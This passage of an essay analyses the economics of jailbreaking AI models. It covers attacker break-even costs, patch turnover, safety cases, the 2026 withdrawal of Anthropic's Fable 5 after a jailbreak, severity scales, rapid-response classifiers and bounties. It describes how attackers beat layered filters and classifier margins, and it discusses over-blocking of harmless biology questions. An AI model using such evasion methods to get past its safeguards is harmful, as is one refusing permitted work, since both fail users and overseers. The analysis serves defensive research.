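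Something similar could happen with safeguards. If a model had no flaws left, neither attackers nor red teamers would gain by searching for them. Once they stopped, nobody would notice when an update opened a new flaw, and the developer might relax safeguards that seemed unnecessary. Searching would then become worthwhile again. On this argument, some jailbreaks should remain, and their number should depend on the resources needed to look for them.

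When pricing errors become easier to find, market prices become more accurate, because traders correct the errors by exploiting them. But exploiting a jailbreak leads to a fix only if the developer notices. Making jailbreaks easier to find therefore makes models safer when the people who find them report them, and more dangerous when they keep them secret.

Under the payoff formula, an attacker breaks even when a day's access is worth the cost of the search divided by the number of days the jailbreak lasts. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of its random search against the best-defended models was $14,200. If the jailbreak lasts ten days, access has to be worth at least $1,420 a day for the attacker to break even.

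| Days of use | Daily value needed after a $278 search | After a $14,200 search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $278 | $14,200 |
| 10 | $27.80 | $1,420 |
| 100 | $2.78 | $142 |

Patching twice as fast has the same effect on the break-even value as doubling the cost of finding the jailbreak. At the earlier figure of $3 per customer per day, someone selling access for ten days would need about 10 customers to recover $278 and about 470 to recover $14,200. Finding 470 customers without the developer noticing would be difficult.

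These thresholds apply best to people who sell access. Someone who wants help with one serious attack may need access for only a day, so faster patching hardly affects them. They may also value success at far more than $14,200. Deterrence therefore works worst against the most determined attackers, and one hobbyist who publishes a method can undo it for the less determined ones.

It would also need constant upkeep. If better software halved the cost of searching every year, a $14,200 search would cost $1,775 after three years, and an attacker who gained ten days of access would break even if it were worth about $178 a day. Attackers deterred from one model may also move to a weaker one.

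### A steady turnover

Turnover is the least demanding kind of equilibrium, since it requires only that patches keep pace with discoveries. The average number of working jailbreaks is then the number discovered per month multiplied by the average number of months each one lasts. If attackers find two a month and each lasts half a month, one is working at any given time, on average.

Sometimes there will be no live jailbreaks, and sometimes two or more. If discoveries are independent and equally likely at any moment (a Poisson process), the chance of at least one live jailbreak is 1 − e^(−L), where L is the average number live. With an average of one, that chance is 63%. Cutting the delay to a tenth of a month, or three days, reduces the average to 0.2 and the chance to 18%.

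| Time until the patch | Average number live | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1 | 63% |
| 3 days | 0.2 | 18% |
| 18 hours | 0.05 | 5% |
| 3.6 hours | 0.01 | 1% |

Turnover fits the evidence better than the alternatives. After years of patching, the UK AI Security Institute could still break every system it tested, and email spam continued after many of its tricks stopped working. Turnover is also compatible with cycles, because the number of working jailbreaks can stay level while one family of them replaces another. But nobody has published the discovery rates and patch delays that would show whether the number is level.

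Turnover may coexist with partial exhaustion, as it can in software. Suppose people find and fix a program's flaws with a half-life of 2.5 years, while new code adds 10 flaws a year. The number of flaws will move towards about 36 and stay there, however many there were at first. New code keeps adding flaws as each older batch runs out.

The rate of discovery is unlikely to stay constant. Faster patches make a jailbreak less useful, so fewer people may look for one. If the rate fell from two a month to one, a three-day delay would leave a 10% chance of a live jailbreak instead of 18%. A new model could raise the rate. If attackers found six jailbreaks a month just after a release, the same delay would leave a 45% chance.

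Secret jailbreaks affect the result even more. Suppose that attackers still find two a month and that the developer patches nine out of ten within three days, but that the tenth escapes notice for six months. The average number live is then

1.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.38,

and the chance of at least one is 75%. Secret jailbreaks are only a tenth of the discoveries but 87% of those working at any given time. Patching known jailbreaks faster would barely change these figures. The developer would have to find the hidden ones sooner.

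An attacker who can choose between models is more likely to find a live jailbreak than you would expect from any one company's figures. If five models each have an independent 18% chance of having a live jailbreak, the chance that at least one has one is 63%. A single model would have the same 63% chance if its developer took 15 days to patch.

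## What a sustainable defence would consist of

### A limit on harm

If attackers keep finding jailbreaks however fast a developer patches them, no developer can promise that its model has none, but it can still try to limit the damage. A defence is sustainable if the developer can use it to keep expected harm below a stated limit, and can indefinitely supply the staff and computing it needs and tolerate its false positives.

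The first half of this definition follows *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one sets a threshold T, which might be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year, and argues that the harm from an AI assistant will stay below it on average. The second half matters because a developer could meet almost any limit for a week by refusing nearly every request.

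A low average success rate does not guarantee low expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service faces 100,000 attempts a year at mild misuse and 100 at severe misuse. A successful attempt at mild misuse does $10 of damage. A successful attempt at severe misuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $1 billion disaster, so it costs $1 million on average.

| | Mild attempts that succeed | Severe attempts that succeed | Average success rate | Expected harm per year |
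|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 1% | 1% | 1% | $1,010,000 |
| Safeguard B | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | $200,000 |

Safeguard B lets through ten times as many attacks as safeguard A but results in a fifth of the damage. A developer aiming for the lowest average would choose A.

The developer would not discover the mistake from experience, because even with safeguard A the disaster would happen only about once in 1,000 years. The developer has to estimate the risk instead. In Clymer and colleagues' method, experts judge how long a novice would need to cause large-scale harm and how long such people are willing to keep trying. Red teamers then measure how much time the safeguards add.

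Suppose 100 people a year want to cause such harm, and the number still willing to continue halves with every five weeks of work. The task takes 40 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unguarded model, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. The safeguards add 20 weeks.

| | Weeks needed | People who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
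| Unguarded model | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Model with safeguards | 30 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

In this example the safeguards remove most of the danger, but the model still adds about one success every eight or nine years. Whether that is acceptable depends on T.

Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer test the safeguards before release, keep testing them afterwards, and act before the estimated risk reaches the threshold. They assume a correction takes up to a month, so the developer has to forecast risk a month ahead and allow for the safeguards suddenly failing altogether. The weakest part of the method is its reliance on expert judgement about how long malicious people will persist, because few data exist to check that judgement.

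### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much harm one jailbreak could do. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch. The company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

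Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to deny foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

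Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputed the severity of the jailbreak the same day. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In the company's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop.

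The government said less in public. *美国“前沿模型武器化”思路“昭然若揭* (董), a Chinese account based on Bloomberg's reporting, says Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that foreign militaries could use for intelligence, but gave no specific reason for the restrictions. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that two days later a senior official blamed Anthropic's conduct, claiming that its response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

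The published evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what this jailbreak added to an attacker's abilities. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the answer, and the government has not published its own. Officials also had some reason for concern apart from those particular vulnerabilities. Within three days of launch, the safeguards had failed to stop something they were meant to stop, and nobody outside the company could easily tell whether the same method would unlock anything worse.

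The two sides settled the matter with the patch described earlier, a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms. On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and to notify the government of malicious activity. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

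According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown of about two and a half weeks added little protection. A rule that withdrew a model after any jailbreak would not be sustainable, since the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested by late 2025. Letting the developer decide when to withdraw a model is also flawed, because the developer loses money whenever it judges a jailbreak to be serious.

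### Safety margins

The Amazon technique reached requests that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. The first group, which includes building ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers are meant to block all of it. They also block the second group, high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, because the company cannot yet tell who has permission. The other two groups make up the safety margin. One is low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, which should often go through, but the classifiers stop a large fraction of it. The other is plainly harmless requests, such as debugging, and the classifiers stop some of these too.

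A margin between the score at which a classifier starts blocking and the score that indicates real harm makes many jailbreaks minor. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is truly harmful, and the developer starts blocking at 40. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any score by 20 points. A harmful request that would have scored 75 now scores 55, and the classifier still blocks it. A request that would have scored 55 now gets through at 35, but it was probably innocent. If blocking had started at 70, the same disguise would have let the harmful request through. A disguise that lowered scores by 40 points would defeat the margin.

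Broad safeguards make a model less useful to ordinary users. At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it chose to block too much at first and narrow the blocking later. Anthropic explains that harmful and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

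The retrained biology classifier, introduced on August 7, removed about 85% of these diversions. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained little. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier generally still caught harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement includes no measurement of whether the classifier had become easier to jailbreak.

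The improvement came about eight weeks after launch, roughly the interval between OpenAI's safety reports on its last two major models. If every new model needed a wide margin for that long, users would almost always face one. Such a margin is therefore sustainable only if the developer can carry most of its refinements over to the next model. Anthropic seems to have partly managed this, since Fable 5.2 blocked fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests.

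### Scoring severity

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0, for a finding of no real consequence, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Four scores determine the level:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it assists;
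- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn of it.

Evaluators add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for instance if the developer cannot quickly fix the fault, but may not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. On a scale like this, adding scores amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, which is how one would calculate expected harm. This also makes sense of the draft's rule that scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 if capability gain is zero, since anything multiplied by zero is zero.

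Capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could find it, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak with the same result would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the Amazon technique would also score at or near zero if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

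The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, which helps a developer judge how urgently to respond. A score may fall because a rival has released a model that does the same thing without a jailbreak, even if total harm from all models is rising. A score can also rise, either because someone posts a secret jailbreak and makes it easier to obtain, or because the jailbreak carries over to a stronger model and lets the attacker do more.

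The companies writing the draft also make some of the products it would be used to judge, and the score for capability gain, which can end an assessment immediately, requires the most judgement. The partners could reduce this weakness by letting outsiders do the scoring.

### Patching from a few examples

How much harm a jailbreak does also depends on how quickly the developer can block it and its variations. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a defender could block a whole kind of attack after seeing one example. The researchers used six attack strategies, including coded text and conversations that escalate gradually. For each strategy, they had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of the example that made other harmful requests. They then trained an input classifier on the imitations and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

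Averaged over three models, the success rate fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions of them, such as the same trick with a different code. Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with them. This is a better result than that of OpenAI's 2023 patch, after which rewording restored over half of the blocked prompts' success, although the models and attacks were different.

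Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody was searching the new classifier for gaps. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. Fast patching shortens the repair, but it does not help the developer notice the attack, and the first few successful attacks always get through. Peng and colleagues say that relying on fast patching alone may be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm.

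Later systems were designed to make the process less resource-intensive and more durable. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. The filter reached its best performance against each new wave of attacks after a median of two updates, and its accuracy on familiar prompts varied by only 0.4% during these updates. This stability matters because a filter that forgot old attacks while learning new ones would let the old ones through again.

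*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system in commercial use at the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies. Staff used to find each new threat, label examples and retrain the filter by hand, which took a few days to a couple of weeks. They could handle three or four new threats a month. A group of AI agents now does most of this work within hours.

The limit of three or four repairs a month may have been a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose a team can deal with four new attacks a month and attackers produce six. The backlog grows by two a month and reaches 24 after a year. However quickly the team handles each case, the defence never reaches the steady turnover described earlier. Automation could make such a defence sustainable by increasing the number of repairs a team can make each month.

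People do not always patch their defences, even when they can see that they have been attacked. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players write defences against prompt injection and attack one another's. Within an hour of a breach, 32% of victims had changed their defence, and later attacks from the same family succeeded less often. When the victim changed nothing, such attacks succeeded 55% of the time. In 15% of cases, the victim used the same family of attack against another player within the hour. Victims thus learned from an attack how to attack as well as defend, which is a reason to keep reports of new jailbreaks private until developers have patched them.

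### Security against usability

A defender that patches quickly can still ruin its product by blocking too much. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, measured this trade-off with an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. The researchers, at the security company Lakera, randomly assigned players to different models and defences in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 people. They rated each defence by

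V = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usability,

where security is the share of attackers who fail, usability is the share of ordinary sessions that finish without a block, and λ is the weight the developer gives to usability. If λ is one half, a defence that blocks everybody scores 0.5, and so does one that stops nobody. Any useful defence has to do better than both.

When the researchers gave a model long instructions to protect the password, its answers to ordinary questions became shorter and their content changed, even when it did not refuse. A developer that tracked only false positives would wrongly conclude that such a defence did not affect ordinary users.

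Each defence caught attacks that the others missed. The researchers tried the last prompt from each session on three defences: a word filter, a second language model acting as a checker, and the long set of instructions. Only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every one of them. In the game, only 2.9% to 6.4% of the players who reached a level combining all three beat it.

Closing a player's session after three blocked prompts stopped 75% of the attacks that had evaded every defence, because most attackers had triggered several blocks before they succeeded. Waiting for three blocks reduces the risk of cutting off honest users. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of an honest user's messages at random, closing the session at the first flag would cut off about 40% of users who send 50 messages, while waiting for a third would cut off 1.4%. An attacker whose prompts the filter flags half the time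 would still have a 95% chance of reaching three flags within ten attempts.

In practice, honest users' flags are not random, since a security engineer may trigger the filter all day. An attacker can also open another account. Pfister and colleagues had to build artificial sessions for their ordinary users, and guarding a password is a much narrower task than guarding against all dangerous uses of a chatbot.

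Their formula counts every successful attack equally, though they suggest that developers could weight attacks by severity. Even with weights, the formula would let a large enough gain in convenience justify any amount of harm. A sustainable defence needs a fixed limit on harm. The developer can then use a formula like this one to choose among the defences that stay within that limit.

### What each measure changes

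An attacker's return on a jailbreak depends on how valuable the access is, how long the jailbreak keeps working, how much effort it took to find, and how many models it works on. Each of the usual proposals mainly affects one of these factors.

| Measure | Main quantity it changes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Layered safeguards | Search cost | Attackers may defeat the layers one at a time |
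| Fast patching | Days of use | Someone has to notice the jailbreak first |
| Bounties | Days of use | Cheap jailbreaks could exhaust the budget |
| Private disclosure | Days of use, on several models at once | Recipients must agree on what is urgent |
| Vetted access | Value of access, for legitimate users | Checking identity is slow |
| Varied defences | Number of models opened | An attacker needs only one model |
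| Shared minimum standards | Search cost on the weakest models | They do not bind everyone |

Layers work best when the attacker cannot tell which one stopped them. Suppose each of three layers independently lets through one attempt in ten. An attacker who has to beat all three at once needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If every refusal shows which layer was responsible, the attacker can solve the first, keep that part of the prompt and move on to the next, and the total drops to about 30. Hiding this information makes things harder for honest users, who want to know why a request failed. Anthropic tells Fable 5's users when a classifier has blocked a request and sent it to a weaker model.

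Bounties pay people to report jailbreaks that they might otherwise keep or sell. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains its models every 24 hours on what it learns. At the rates mentioned earlier, someone who sold access to 100 customers at $3 a day for 30 days would earn $9,000, so a $10,000 bounty should tempt them. But Timm and colleagues found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $5,000 in total. At $10,000 each, those would have cost its developer $180,000, and many more would follow. A developer can afford bounties when jailbreaks are expensive to find, or when it pays only once for each underlying weakness. No realistic bounty would tempt someone who wants the jailbreak for their own attack.

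Private disclosure lets the developer of a hosted model fix it before anyone else learns the method. If the finder tells every affected company at once, attackers also lose the chance to switch to another model. The Amazon report shows how disclosure can go wrong when recipients disagree about the importance of a finding. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, notify the government of significant findings and share the new safeguards for testing.

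Vetted access removes a reason for legitimate users to jailbreak. A biologist with approved access to Mythos 5.2 has nothing to gain from a jailbreak of Fable 5.2, and the developer can keep a wide margin for everyone else without stopping the biologist's work. Criminals value access as much as before, and they may try to steal an approved account. But identity checks can slow their search for jailbreaks, because someone who needs a new identity after every ban can make fewer failed attempts. These checks are hard to apply to everybody. When the government's order arrived in June, Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners quickly enough to keep the model running for Americans.

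Variety makes a single system harder to break, but it also makes it more likely that an attacker can break at least one model in the industry. Within a system, an attacker must get past every layer, so layers with different weaknesses protect better than similar ones. Across companies, an attacker needs to jailbreak only one model. If the five models in the earlier example all had the same weaknesses, an attacker who tried every model would succeed 18% of the time instead of 63%. But when weaknesses vary, each jailbreak works on fewer models, so it is worth less to its finder and a single discovery cannot expose the whole industry.

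Shared minimum standards address the patient attacker by making the most easily jailbroken capable model harder to jailbreak. On the figures from Timm and colleagues, that model also has by far the most room for improvement. A standard could set a minimum amount of searching needed to find a jailbreak for each dangerous subject and a maximum patch delay. Each company could still choose its own methods, which would preserve some variety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes US legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits. Amodei runs Anthropic and would gain if competitors had to match its spending, but the case for minimum standards does not depend on his support.

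These measures are easier to sustain together. Layered defences and minimum standards make jailbreaks rarer, which leaves fewer to patch and makes bounties affordable. Making jailbreaks hard to find matters most for preventing severe misuse, since a single day of access may be enough to carry it out. For mild misuse, quick repairs may be enough, and the developer can accept a narrower margin in exchange for fewer false positives.

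### Holding back a model

If none of this keeps the estimated risk below the limit, the developer can decline to release the model, as Anthropic has done. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. The six-week delay in the headline is separate and concerns the initial training of a future model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay's main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

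The public cannot jailbreak an unreleased model, so a pause protects against severe misuse better than any classifier. But the company gives up revenue, and the protection lasts only until a competitor offers the same abilities with weaker safeguards. In the essay, Amodei estimated that US companies were rarely more than a few months apart. A single firm could therefore use a pause to finish its safeguards, but not as a substitute for them.

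A pause is also less disruptive than a withdrawal. When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, customers had already begun to rely on it, and Anthropic had to train a new classifier in a hurry. A developer that tests its classifiers against the limit before launch also has time to reduce false positives.

### What published weights leave to defend

None of these measures works well on a model whose weights are public, because the developer does not control downloaded copies. A jailbreak may keep working on a downloaded copy for as long as anyone keeps the file, and bounties and disclosure would improve only later versions.

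This limits what the developer of a hosted model can achieve. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, safeguards on a new ability mainly delay its misuse. On the severity scale, capability gain falls towards zero as open models catch up. The developer could then drop safeguards on that ability and move the effort to newer abilities, which would help keep the total cost bearable. But it would meet its own limit on added harm while the danger to the public stayed the same or grew.

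At that point the remaining defences are outside the model, such as repairing vulnerable software before attackers reach it. Clymer and colleagues mention that open models could offset some of their own danger by making society more resilient, but leave this out of their safety case. Safeguards can get in the way of software repairs. Anthropic argues that it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix vulnerabilities that many available models can also find, and aims to stop it only from finding flaws that other models would miss. If the margin stays wide after attackers have found another tool, it mostly hinders the people doing the repairs.
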